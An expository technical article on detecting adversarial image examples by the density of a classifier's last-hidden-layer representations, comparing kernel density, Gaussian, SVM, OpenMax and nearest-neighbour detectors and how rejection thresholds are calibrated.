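# Detecting adversarial examples by the density of their last-hidden-layer representations

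## What does it mean to reject an input by its last hidden layer?

An image classifier assigns an image a label from a fixed list. Neural networks do this well on ordinary images, but a small, deliberate change to an image can usually make them return a wrong label. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Some defences let the classifier reject an image instead of labelling it. A density detector bases this decision on the last hidden layer, which produces the vector of numbers that the network uses to score the classes. The detector rejects an image if few training images produced vectors near its own.

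### From pixels to a label

*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the iCub, a humanoid robot, recognises objects. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, transforms these numbers layer by layer, and one of its last layers, fc7, produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier for each object the robot has learned then computes a score from that vector, and the image gets the label of the highest-scoring object.

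An ordinary network has the same parts in one piece. Each hidden layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and commonly applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The output of the last hidden layer for an input x is its representation, φ(x), and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. The final step computes one score, or logit, for each of the K classes:

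zₖ = wₖ · φ(x) + bₖ

Training sets the weights wₖ and the offset bₖ. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and serve as class probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the network returns that class.

Because the logits are linear in φ(x), class k outscores class j on one side of a flat surface in feature space. The region where the classifier predicts class k is the intersection of K − 1 such half-spaces. Together, the K regions fill the entire space (ignoring ties), leaving no region for "none of these". The training images may occupy only a small part of each region, but the classifier assigns the same label to the rest of it.

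Softmax probabilities do not fall with distance from the training data. If two classes have zero offsets and one logit exceeds the other by 1, softmax gives the leading class about 73%. Multiplying the representation by ten increases the gap to 10 and the probability to 99.995%, although the new point may lie far from every training example. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a related result for the input itself. Under a mild condition on a ReLU network, scaling almost any input by a large enough factor brings the probability of some class arbitrarily close to 1. As Hein and colleagues note, the theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have an upper limit, but it still explains why a threshold on the softmax output is a poor test of distance from the data. Hein and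 colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose class scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from the data, an RBF network gives all classes nearly equal probability.

### Adversarial examples and their size

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) starts with a natural input x, one that nobody has tampered with, which the network labels l. An input x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x and the network gives it a different label. The example is targeted if the attacker chose that label in advance.

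Whether x′ is close to x depends on how distance is measured. The perturbation is δ = x′ − x. Its L2 norm is √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the straight-line distance, and its L∞ norm is maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both measures, which is smaller in L2 but much larger in L∞. A claim of robustness must therefore specify a norm and a limit on the perturbation, usually written ε.

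To find an adversarial example by gradient descent, the attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the difference between the correct logit and the largest other logit. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces this difference, and repeats the process until the label changes. If a step moves the image more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back within that limit.

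This procedure does not use the location of the training representations. The attacker only needs a wrong class to have the highest logit, so φ(x′) may land anywhere in that class's region, including parts with no training representations. Density detectors assume that it lands in these empty parts, but Melis and colleagues already described adversarial examples whose representations lie among training examples of another class.

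### Where the option to reject comes from

The reject option is much older than the attacks. Chow (1957) treated machine reading of characters as a decision under risk and assigned separate weights to an error, a rejection and a correct reading. In 1970 he published the optimal rule for such a system. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, state it in general form: abstain when the expected loss of the best available label exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and a rejection costs c. The expected loss of the best label is then 1 − maxₖ p(k | x), and Chow's rule becomes:

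reject x if maxₖ p(k | x) < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two classes and c = 0.2, where Chow's rule gives a label only when one class has a probability of at least 0.8. The decision is the same at a probability of 0.88 as at 0.96.

The rule is optimal if the probabilities are the true ones. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they are usually unknown in real problems. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did poorly when the estimates contained large errors. An attacker designs an adversarial example to produce such an error. The attack that Carlini and Wagner use has a setting for how far the wrong class's logit should exceed the next highest, so an attacker can aim for a probability well above a threshold of 0.8.

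A classifier can also reject an input because it resembles nothing in the training set. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty rejection and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, which covers inputs the model cannot label reliably, for example because two classes overlap. Chow's rule addresses ambiguity and uses the probability of each class given the input, P(Y | X), whereas novelty rejection needs the density of the inputs themselves, P(X), which an ordinary classifier does not estimate. The survey lists deliberately misleading inputs as one source of novel test data. Adversarial images are not obviously novel, though, because each is by definition very close to a natural image, so any novelty must appear somewhere other than in the pixels.

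*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) made this argument for open-set recognition, the problem of recognising known classes while rejecting objects from classes absent from training. A network with a softmax output has to assign every image to a known class, so in their example it labels a picture of rocks as a baseball. Earlier work had defined "open space risk" as the risk of labelling data far from known training samples, without saying how or in what space to measure the distance. Bendale and Boult proposed measuring it in a feature space inside the network. Their method, OpenMax, compares an input's activations with the average activations of the network's favoured class. These activations come from what they call the penultimate layer, but that layer holds the logits, one step after φ(x). In their illustration, OpenMax rejects an image of a hammerhead shark that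 an attacker has altered so that the network sees a scuba diver. They expected the method to miss an alteration from hammerhead to great white shark, because the two classes have activations that are too similar. They ran no experiments on adversarial images, reasoning that the result would depend mostly on which pairs of classes they chose.

Melis and colleagues applied the idea to the last hidden layer. They put support vector machines (SVMs) with RBF kernels on top of the iCub's 4,096 features. The scores of these classifiers decrease with distance from the training data. The system accepted the highest-scoring class only if its score was positive, and otherwise treated the image as adversarial.

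### A threshold or an extra class

Rejection by the last hidden layer takes two forms. With a threshold, the system computes a density score s(φ(x)), high where training representations are plentiful, and compares it with a fixed number τ:

reject x if s(φ(x)) < τ; otherwise return the class with the largest logit

A classifier with a reject class has K + 1 outputs and rejects an input when the extra output is the largest. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) points out that this can be equivalent to rejecting by a threshold. If the class scores decrease away from the data, rejecting every input whose best score is at or below a threshold amounts to adding a class whose score always equals that threshold. A trained reject class is more flexible because its score varies with the input, in a way that depends on the training examples.

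The forms also require different work from the engineer. A density threshold fits what Hendrickx and colleagues call a dependent rejector, which uses quantities the predictor has already computed, and an engineer can add it to a finished network. A trained reject class is an integrated rejector, so training can adjust prediction and rejection to each other, but the engineer needs a training procedure designed for both.

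### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Raising τ never lowers either rate, so neither is informative on its own. Carlini and Wagner report results for two detectors that were trained on adversarial examples and don't use density. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the detectors caught at least 98% of the adversarial examples from an attack that wasn't designed to evade them. On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% required a false positive rate of 40%. If 10 of every 1,000 incoming images were adversarial, a detector with the CIFAR-10 rates would reject 7 of them, along with 396 of the 990 clean images.

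Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as τ varies. It equals the probability that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean input, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use in practice, so two detectors with equal AUROC can differ substantially at a false positive rate of 5%. It also depends on the attack, so the same detector's AUROC can change with a new set of adversarial examples.

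### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner evaluate detectors against three attackers, who differ in their knowledge of the defence.

- The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone. This is an unaware attack.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and searches for an input that fools the classifier and passes the detector together. This is an adaptive attack with full access.
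- The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

The limited-knowledge attacker can still mount an adaptive attack by training a substitute model. In one experiment, Carlini and Wagner split the training set in half, gave one half to the attacker and the other to the defender, and had each train a model. The attacker constructs adversarial examples against their own model and relies on transferability, the tendency of examples that fool one model to fool another trained for the same task.

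The zero-knowledge test is the easiest, and in their view any defence should pass it trivially. The limited-knowledge test is informative only for a detector that passes the zero-knowledge test and fails the perfect-knowledge one. If an attacker unaware of the detector already succeeds, they do not need a substitute, and if full access does not help, partial access will not either.

The main difficulty for a perfect-knowledge attacker is writing a loss function that captures both aims, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and works well with gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was, so a high detection rate under an adaptive attack may be due to a weak attack.

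### Scoring a classifier that may reject

Standard accuracy doesn't define how to score a rejection, and the usual convention scores it differently on clean and attacked inputs. Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejected clean image as an error. On attacked images, they count either a rejection or the image's original label as correct. They set the rejection threshold so that the system rejects 10% of clean images.

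This convention has an odd effect at very small perturbations. An image that the detector rejects even when clean counts as an error at ε = 0 and as a success as soon as ε is slightly above zero, although almost nothing about it has changed. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, avoids the jump by testing both conditions on the same image. Write f for the whole system, y for the true label and ⊥ for a rejection. The system is robust at x up to distance ε if

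f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ within distance ε of x

Robust risk with detection is the share of images that fail this test. The first condition rules out a defence that rejects every input, which would otherwise score perfectly under attack. The second condition covers every permitted perturbation, but an experiment can try only those an attack finds. Measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a stronger attack can lower it.

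Experimental papers often report a simpler quantity. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) computes the joint success rate, which is the fraction of inputs classified correctly before the attack for which the attack both changes the label and passes the detector. Robust accuracy is one minus that rate. If an attack changes the label on 90% of the images and 20% of those pass the detector, the joint success rate is 18% and the robust accuracy is 82%. This calculation leaves out rejections of clean images, so a detector that rejected every input would have a robust accuracy of 100%. Robust accuracy should therefore be reported with the false positive rate.

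## How is density measured in the last hidden layer, and where is the threshold set?

A density detector can use any score s(φ(x)) that is high near the training representations and low far from them. Researchers have used at least five such scores, which differ mainly in which training images they compare an input with and what shape they assume for the data.

### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, put a bump over every training representation and average the heights of the bumps at the new point. Each bump is a Gaussian kernel, with height 1 at the training point and heights close to zero far away. The network first predicts a class t, and the detector then uses only the training images of that class:

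s(φ(x)) = (1/nₜ) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the nₜ training images of class t, and the bandwidth σ sets the width of the bumps. For the last hidden layer, Feinman and colleagues omit the factor 1/nₜ. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs if all classes have the same number of training images.

Suppose the last hidden layer has only two units, σ is 1, and class A has three training images with representations (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). For a new image at (0.3, 0.3), the squared distances to the three points are 0.18, 0.58 and 0.58, the kernel values are 0.84, 0.56 and 0.56, and their mean is about 0.65. For another image at (4,4), the squared distances are 32, 25 and 25, and the mean kernel value is about 10⁻¹¹.

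Suppose the classifier computes the logit of class A with weights (1,1), and the logit of the rival class B is always 0. At (0.3, 0.3) the logit of class A is 0.6, and softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.65. At (4,4) the logit is 8 and the probability is about 0.9997, although the density is lower there. Any τ between the two densities rejects the image at (4,4) and keeps the one at (0.3, 0.3). No minimum on the softmax probability can do this, because the image at (4,4) has the higher probability.

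Restricting the sum to the predicted class matters when an image has just crossed a class boundary. Suppose class B has training points at (−3,−3), (−4,−3) and (−3,−4), and an image lies at (−0.05, −0.05). The logit of A is −0.1, so the classifier predicts B. The image is very close to A's training point at (0,0), and the mean kernel value over A's points is 0.55. Over B's points it is about 10⁻⁸, so the detector rejects the image, whereas a detector that accepted neighbours of any class would accept it.

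The detector works only if σ is chosen well. With σ = 0.1, the density at (0.3, 0.3) drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, although the point lies between three training examples. Feinman and colleagues call such an estimate "spiky" because it has a narrow peak at each training point and gaps everywhere else. The detector would then reject ordinary new images. With σ = 10, the densities at (0.3, 0.3) and (4, 4) are 0.996 and 0.76, a ratio of 1.3, compared with about 70 billion at σ = 1. Small differences between clean images could easily hide a ratio of 1.3. More training data helps because it shrinks the gaps between points, so a smaller σ no longer leaves holes.

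Feinman and colleagues choose the σ that maximises the log-likelihood of the training data, which is a standard method. It requires two things that the formula above leaves out. The kernel needs a normalising factor proportional to 1/σᵈ, where d is the number of units in the layer, because without it the likelihood would always increase with σ. The density at each training point must also be computed from the other points only. Otherwise the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero, because each point sits at the peak of its own kernel, which gets taller as it narrows. For the three points of class A, leaving out each point in turn gives a best σ of about 1.1.

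The detector uses the negative logarithm of the density, which is 0.43 at (0.3, 0.3) and 25.4 at (4,4). Taking the logarithm does not change the ranking, but it keeps the numbers manageable. In a layer with hundreds of units, squared distances can be so large relative to σ² that a computer rounds every kernel value to zero. All distant inputs then get the same score unless the program works with logarithms throughout. At (4,4), far from the data, the negative logarithm is close to 25, the squared distance to the nearest training points, because these points supply almost the whole sum.

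### One Gaussian per class

A kernel density follows the training points wherever they lie. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, instead assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Every class has its own mean μₖ, the average of its training representations, but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the clouds extend in each direction. To estimate Σ, the method subtracts from each training representation the mean of its class, multiplies the resulting column vector by its own transpose, and averages these matrices over the whole training set. The score is:

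s(φ(x)) = maxₖ −(φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the training data vary more. With class A as the only class in the example, the mean is (1/3, 1/3), and the squared distance is 0.02 for the image at (0.3, 0.3) and 242 for the one at (4, 4). A point one unit from the mean has a squared distance of 9 if it lies along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but only 3 if it lies at right angles to that line, because the three training points are more spread out in the second direction.

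Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian shape by a link to softmax. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-density of class k is, up to a constant,

−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹φ − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in φ, so the result is exactly a softmax classifier with weights wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ. But the cancelled term is what makes the density fall toward zero far from the data. A softmax classifier can therefore match the Gaussian model's class probabilities everywhere without indicating whether the input is typical of any class.

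A softmax classifier can be derived from Gaussian classes, but it also suits representations of many other shapes, so using one doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features of a trained network "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as with softmax. This supports using the class means and the covariance to summarize where the classes lie, but it says less about the edges of the classes, where a detector has to set its threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a standard normality test to the last-hidden-layer vectors of each class, and the vectors failed it at the 5% level. With thousands of images per class, such a test can detect small departures from normality, so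 the failure doesn't show that the score is useless.

Before measuring the distance, the published method also changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the score. Lee and colleagues found that this separates normal from abnormal inputs better. Finally, the method combines scores from several layers.

### A support vector machine on the last layer

Sotgiu and colleagues gave the name Neural Rejection to the defence that Melis and colleagues built for the iCub. Each class has its own SVM, trained to separate that class from all the others. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, write out the decision function. For class k, the score before any threshold is:

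sₖ(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²) + bₖ

Here yᵢ is +1 if training image i belongs to class k and −1 otherwise. SVM training sets the nonnegative weights αᵢ and the offset bₖ. The width parameter γ corresponds to 1/σ² in the kernel density.

The formula resembles a kernel density, but training gives a positive weight αᵢ only to support vectors, the images that help fix the boundary between classes. An image deep inside its class may have a weight of zero, so even many such images can add nothing to the score around them. Images of other classes lower the score. The score measures how strongly the training data support a label at that point, which usually rises with density but is not the same thing.

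Far from all support vectors, every kernel value is close to zero, so the score for class k is approximately bₖ. Melis and colleagues reject an input when no score is positive, so their rule rejects distant inputs only if every bₖ is zero or negative. If just one class has a positive bₖ, distant inputs are assigned to that class. They chose γ by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest, and kept the value with the best recognition accuracy. This procedure doesn't test whether the kernel is narrow enough to reject well.

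Crecchi and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 images, the detector had 736 support vectors for MNIST and about 5,260 for CIFAR-10, and it must compare every new input with all of them. SVM training picks the support vectors from the training images and cannot move them. Crecchi and colleagues therefore used a small RBF network instead, in which training also adjusts the positions of the reference points and gives each one its own width. With 10 reference points for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images changed by less than half a percentage point.

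### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult also start from class means, but they ask how unusual a distance is for the class in question. OpenMax works on the logits, although the same calculation would be possible on the last hidden layer. The preparation has three steps:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the average. Bendale and Boult mix straight-line distance with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors.
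3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.

The fitted curve gives Fₖ(x), the probability that a distance as large as that of x marks an outlier for class k. It is near 0 for typical members of the class and approaches 1 for distant inputs. When a new image arrives, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the largest logits and shrinks each of them. The class in place r of the ranking keeps the fraction

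ωₖ(x) = 1 − ((10 − r)/10) · Fₖ(x)

of its logit. The removed amounts add up to the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and softmax then runs over all K + 1 values. OpenMax rejects the image if the unknown class wins or if the winning probability is too low. Bendale and Boult describe the outlier factor as the Weibull distribution function. Their printed algorithm has 1 − Fₖ in its place, which would shrink the logits of typical inputs and leave those of distant ones alone, so it is presumably a slip.

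If an image's largest logit is 10, all others are 0, and F is 0.8 for the leading class, OpenMax multiplies that class's logit by 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, which reduces it to 2.8. The other 7.2 goes to the unknown class, which then has the largest logit, so OpenMax rejects the image. In this example, OpenMax rejects whenever F exceeds about 0.56.

The number of distances used in the Weibull fit acts as an implicit threshold. Bendale and Boult found that using more distances made OpenMax reject more images from unknown classes but also more valid ones, and that overall performance got worse beyond 20 distances. They recommend using training images and a sample of images from unknown classes to search for the best values of this number and the other parameters.

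### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A kernel density fixes a radius and in effect counts the training points within it. The nearest-neighbour method fixes the count and measures the radius. Sun and colleagues compute the distance from an input to its m-th nearest training representation (the literature calls this number k) and use its negative as the score:

s(φ(x)) = −‖u(x) − u(x₍ₘ₎)‖, where u(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖

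If the radius is small, m training points lie close to the input, so the density there is high. The method assumes no shape for the data and needs no bandwidth, but the user must choose m. If m is 1, inputs near a single stray training image are accepted. If m exceeds the number of images in a class, the radius must extend into other classes. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 500 per class.

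Dividing by ‖φ(x)‖ scales every representation to length 1. Sun and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour distances in an ordinary classifier's features perform poorly without normalisation, and they name it as one of the keys to making the method work. But normalisation also removes differences in length. In the two-dimensional example, the nearest training point is 0.42 away from (0.3, 0.3) and 5 away from (4, 4) before normalisation. Afterwards, both images are at (0.71, 0.71) and get the same score. A normalised detector therefore misses inputs whose representations are unusually long but point in a familiar direction, and lengthening a representation is one way to raise the softmax probability.

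Sun and colleagues compared their nearest-neighbour detector with one based on the Mahalanobis distance on the same CIFAR-10 network, using ordinary photographs from five other datasets as the inputs to reject. With each threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 38% of the foreign images on average and the nearest-neighbour detector 29%. The Mahalanobis detector did better on three of the five datasets, but its average was worse because it accepted 68% and 84% of the images from the other two. Its performance thus seems to depend on how well its Gaussian assumption suits the foreign data, while the nearest-neighbour detector is more consistent. Foreign photographs are not adversarial examples, so these results do not show which detector is better against an attacker.

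A detector can also use the neighbours' labels. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) counts the neighbours whose label differs from the predicted one, and treats a high count as a lack of support for the prediction. An image just across a class boundary, such as the one at (−0.05, −0.05), would fail this test even though it has close neighbours. The method searches for neighbours in every layer, but *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) cites earlier work in which the method detected adversarial examples best when it used only the penultimate layer.

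### What the estimators cost

The amount of computation per input depends mostly on how many stored vectors the detector compares it with. The figures in the table are for a network with 512 units in the last hidden layer, ten classes and 50,000 training images, like the CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues. The row for Neural Rejection is based on the number of support vectors that Crecchi and colleagues counted after training on 10,000 images.

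| Estimator | Stored after fitting | Compared with each input | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 50,000 representations and σ | 5,000 representations of the predicted class | 2.6 million |
| Gaussian classes | 10 means and a 512 × 512 matrix | 10 means | 0.27 million |
| Neural Rejection | about 5,260 support vectors with weights | all support vectors | 2.7 million |
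| OpenMax | 10 mean logit vectors and their Weibull parameters | 10 means | about 100 |
| Nearest neighbours | 50,000 representations | all representations | 26 million |

The Gaussian model takes little compute because all classes share Σ. The detector can transform φ(x) once with a 512 × 512 matrix and then measure Euclidean distances to the ten means. Lee and colleagues also change the input before scoring, which adds a backward pass through the whole network and a second forward pass.

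Nearest-neighbour search needs the most arithmetic, but fast software exists for it. Sun and colleagues computed the training representations once and searched them with Faiss, a library for finding similar vectors. They point out that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images.

The Gaussian model has a different difficulty because it must invert the covariance matrix Σ. With 4,096 features, as on the iCub, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. In one experiment Melis and colleagues used 2,800 images, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse. An engineer would first have to reduce the number of features or add a correction to the matrix. Even when an inverse exists, Sun and colleagues warn that computing it can be numerically unstable.

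### Setting the threshold from clean scores

The detector needs a threshold τ to determine which scores are low enough to reject. Engineers usually decide what share of clean images the system may reject and set τ at the matching quantile of clean-image scores. To reject 5%, they score 1,000 clean images and use the 50th lowest score as τ. Sun and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report results at thresholds that accept 95% of clean inputs, while Crecchi and colleagues and Sotgiu and colleagues reject 10%. The right share depends on what happens after a rejection. Melis and colleagues suggest that the iCub robot could ask its human teacher to name the object, so a false alarm would lead to one extra question. A system without such a fallback needs a lower false-alarm rate.

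If a new clean image comes from the same source as the 1,000 calibration images and the detector treats all of them alike, the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the joint ranking. It falls below τ in 50 of these places, so the chance of rejection is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This argument requires no assumption about the distribution of the scores. Conformal prediction, the statistical framework that Papernot and McDaniel use, builds on the same argument.

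The calibration images must be held out, meaning that neither the network nor the detector has learned from them. One reason is that a training image's kernel density includes the bump centred on that image. With σ = 0.1, each of the three training points of class A scores 1/3, almost entirely from its own bump, while the new image at (0.3, 0.3) scores 5 × 10⁻⁹. A threshold based on the training scores would reject nearly every new image. Leaving out each training image's own bump fixes this, but the network has also learned from these images. Training pulled their representations towards the right side of the class boundaries, so unseen images tend to land further out. Both effects make the training scores too high, which makes τ too high, so the detector rejects more clean images than intended.

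*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a method that computes the neighbour distance of every image in a reference dataset, sorts the n distances in ascending order and places the cut-off at position n(1 − α), where α is the share of clean inputs to reject. With 10,000 images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 9,500th distance. This works if the network never trained on the reference images, but it is easy to use training images by mistake, which makes the cut-off too strict.

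Sotgiu and colleagues split the data earlier. They trained their networks on 30,000 images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10, then trained the SVMs on other images, so the SVMs learned from representations like those the network produces for unseen images. This split leaves less data for training the network.

Setting τ on held-out images still leaves sampling error. With 1,000 calibration images and a target false positive rate of 5%, the actual rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With a target of 1%, τ depends on the ten lowest scores, and the actual rate may be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Setting τ accurately for a low false positive rate therefore requires a large calibration set.

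The rank argument also fails if clean images change after calibration, for instance because a new camera produces more noise. Feinman and colleagues accounted for this in their tests by counting images with random noise as clean, so a detector that rejected every noisy image would have scored badly. Calibrating on noise-free images alone would not have revealed this problem.

Setting the threshold at a quantile of the clean scores controls the false positive rate but not the detection rate, which depends on where the scores of adversarial examples fall. Clean scores contain no information about that. Bendale and Boult raise a similar objection to a fixed cut-off on their outlier probability, because the right value depends on unknown inputs that nobody can sample in advance. Some detectors use attacks to set other parameters. Lee and colleagues, for example, use clean and adversarial images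 to train the weights that combine their layers' scores, so the weights may work better against those attacks than against others.

### One threshold or one for each class

A single τ is equally strict for all classes only if their scores have the same scale. A class C could have the same triangular arrangement as A but be three times as wide, with training points at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3). An image at (0.9, 0.9) would then have the same position relative to C as the image at (0.3, 0.3) has relative to A, but with σ = 1 its density would be 0.07 instead of 0.65, and a threshold of 0.1 would reject it. A threshold that rejects 5% of all clean images could therefore reject almost none from a compact class and 10% or more from a varied one.

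The estimators differ in how they handle classes that are more spread out than others. The Gaussian model corrects for directions in which all classes vary more, but it doesn't correct for one class being wider than another because the classes share a covariance matrix Σ. Bendale and Boult rejected a single maximum distance because the logit vectors of different classes were too uneven. Their separate Weibull fits for each class put the distances on a common scale, from typical to extreme for that class. In Neural Rejection, each class has its own offset bₖ, and changing it has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for that class. In one experiment, Melis and colleagues used a validation set to raise each SVM's rate of missed class members by 5%. Sotgiu and colleagues used one threshold for all classes.

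Setting a separate quantile for each predicted class would even out the false positive rates, but it leaves less calibration data for each threshold. If 1,000 held-out images fall evenly into ten classes, each threshold is estimated from 100 scores, and a target false positive rate of 5% can produce a true rate between about 2% and 10%. The ImageNet validation set that Bendale and Boult used has 50,000 images for 1,000 classes, or 50 per class, so a 5% quantile would depend on the two or three lowest scores. A fitted curve such as the Weibull gives steadier thresholds from so few images if it has the right shape.

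## How does a trained reject class differ from a density threshold?

A threshold is already a simple reject class. The rule that Sotgiu and colleagues use, which rejects an input if no class score exceeds a fixed number θ, is equivalent to adding a constant output:

s₀(x) = θ; return the class with the largest of s₀(x), s₁(x), …, s_K(x)

If θ is 0.5 and the best ordinary class has a score of 0.3, the extra output is the largest, so the system rejects the input. If the best ordinary class has a score of 0.7, the system returns that class.

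A reject class with a constant score rejects remote inputs only if the other classes' scores decrease with distance from the data, and the logits of an ordinary network don't. In the two-dimensional example above, the logit of class A is the sum of the two coordinates and the logit of class B is 0. A constant reject score of 1 would reject the ordinary image at (0.3, 0.3), whose highest logit is 0.6, and accept the remote one at (4, 4), whose highest logit is 8.

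A detector that takes its label from the logits and its density from a separate estimate needs an extra output that depends on both:

z₀(x) = maxₖ zₖ(x) + τ − s(φ(x))

The extra output exceeds every logit exactly when the density s(φ(x)) is below τ. Any density threshold therefore has an equivalent reject class, but a fixed formula computes that class's output from the density.

### What changes when the network learns the extra output

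A trained reject class usually adds a logit to the final layer, z₀ = w₀ · φ(x) + b₀, and training sets its weights and offset like those of any other class. This requires examples of what to reject. Without them, lowering b₀ would always reduce the training loss, so z₀ would fall until the network never chose the reject class. A density detector needs only ordinary training images, which Sotgiu and colleagues consider an advantage of their method because generating adversarial examples for training takes a lot of computation.

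The learned output also covers a different region from a density threshold. It rejects a point when its logit exceeds the K others, so its region is an intersection of K half-spaces. Such a region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The empty part of feature space surrounds the classes and is not convex. In the example, (4, 4) and (−10, −10) are both far from the training data, but the segment between them passes through the training points (0, 0) of class A and (−3, −3) of class B. A linear output that rejects both remote points must also reject these two training points, while a density threshold can keep them and still reject the remote points.

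Suppose the network learns the reject logit z₀ = 2(φ₁ + φ₂) − 4, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two coordinates. This logit exceeds class A's wherever the coordinates add up to more than 4, so the network rejects (4, 4) and accepts (0.3, 0.3). At (5, −4), the logits of A, B and the reject class are 1, 0 and −2. The network classifies this point as A, although the mean kernel value over A's training points is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies to a ReLU network with an extra output. Far from the data, some class gets a probability close to 1, and it may be an ordinary class.

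These limits hold for a fixed φ. If training also adjusts the earlier layers, the network can move scattered reject examples into one convex region, but training encourages this only for the kinds of examples it includes. There is some evidence that the earlier layers do need to change. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) found that clean and adversarial representations with the same label overlapped in an ordinary classifier, which made them hard to separate by distance. It trains the network to give adversarial representations their own clusters and then detects them by distance. This detector works much like a density threshold but, like a reject class, needs adversarial examples for training.

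### Adversarial examples as an extra class

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. The argument is not airtight, since classifiers also mislabel some untouched test images. In most of their experiments, though, a statistical test could tell a batch of 50 adversarial inputs from training data. The test couldn't identify individual adversarial images, so they trained the classifier to do so:

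1. Train a network on the clean images.
2. Attack this network to make adversarial examples from the training images.
3. Give all of these examples the label K + 1.
4. Train a new network on both sets, with two clean images for every adversarial one.

They used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes a few pixels, chosen one after another for their effect on the output. On MNIST, the new network rejected at least 99.7% of FGSM examples with ε of 0.2 or more, and 84% of JSMA examples. It also rejected about 0.5% of clean digits, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

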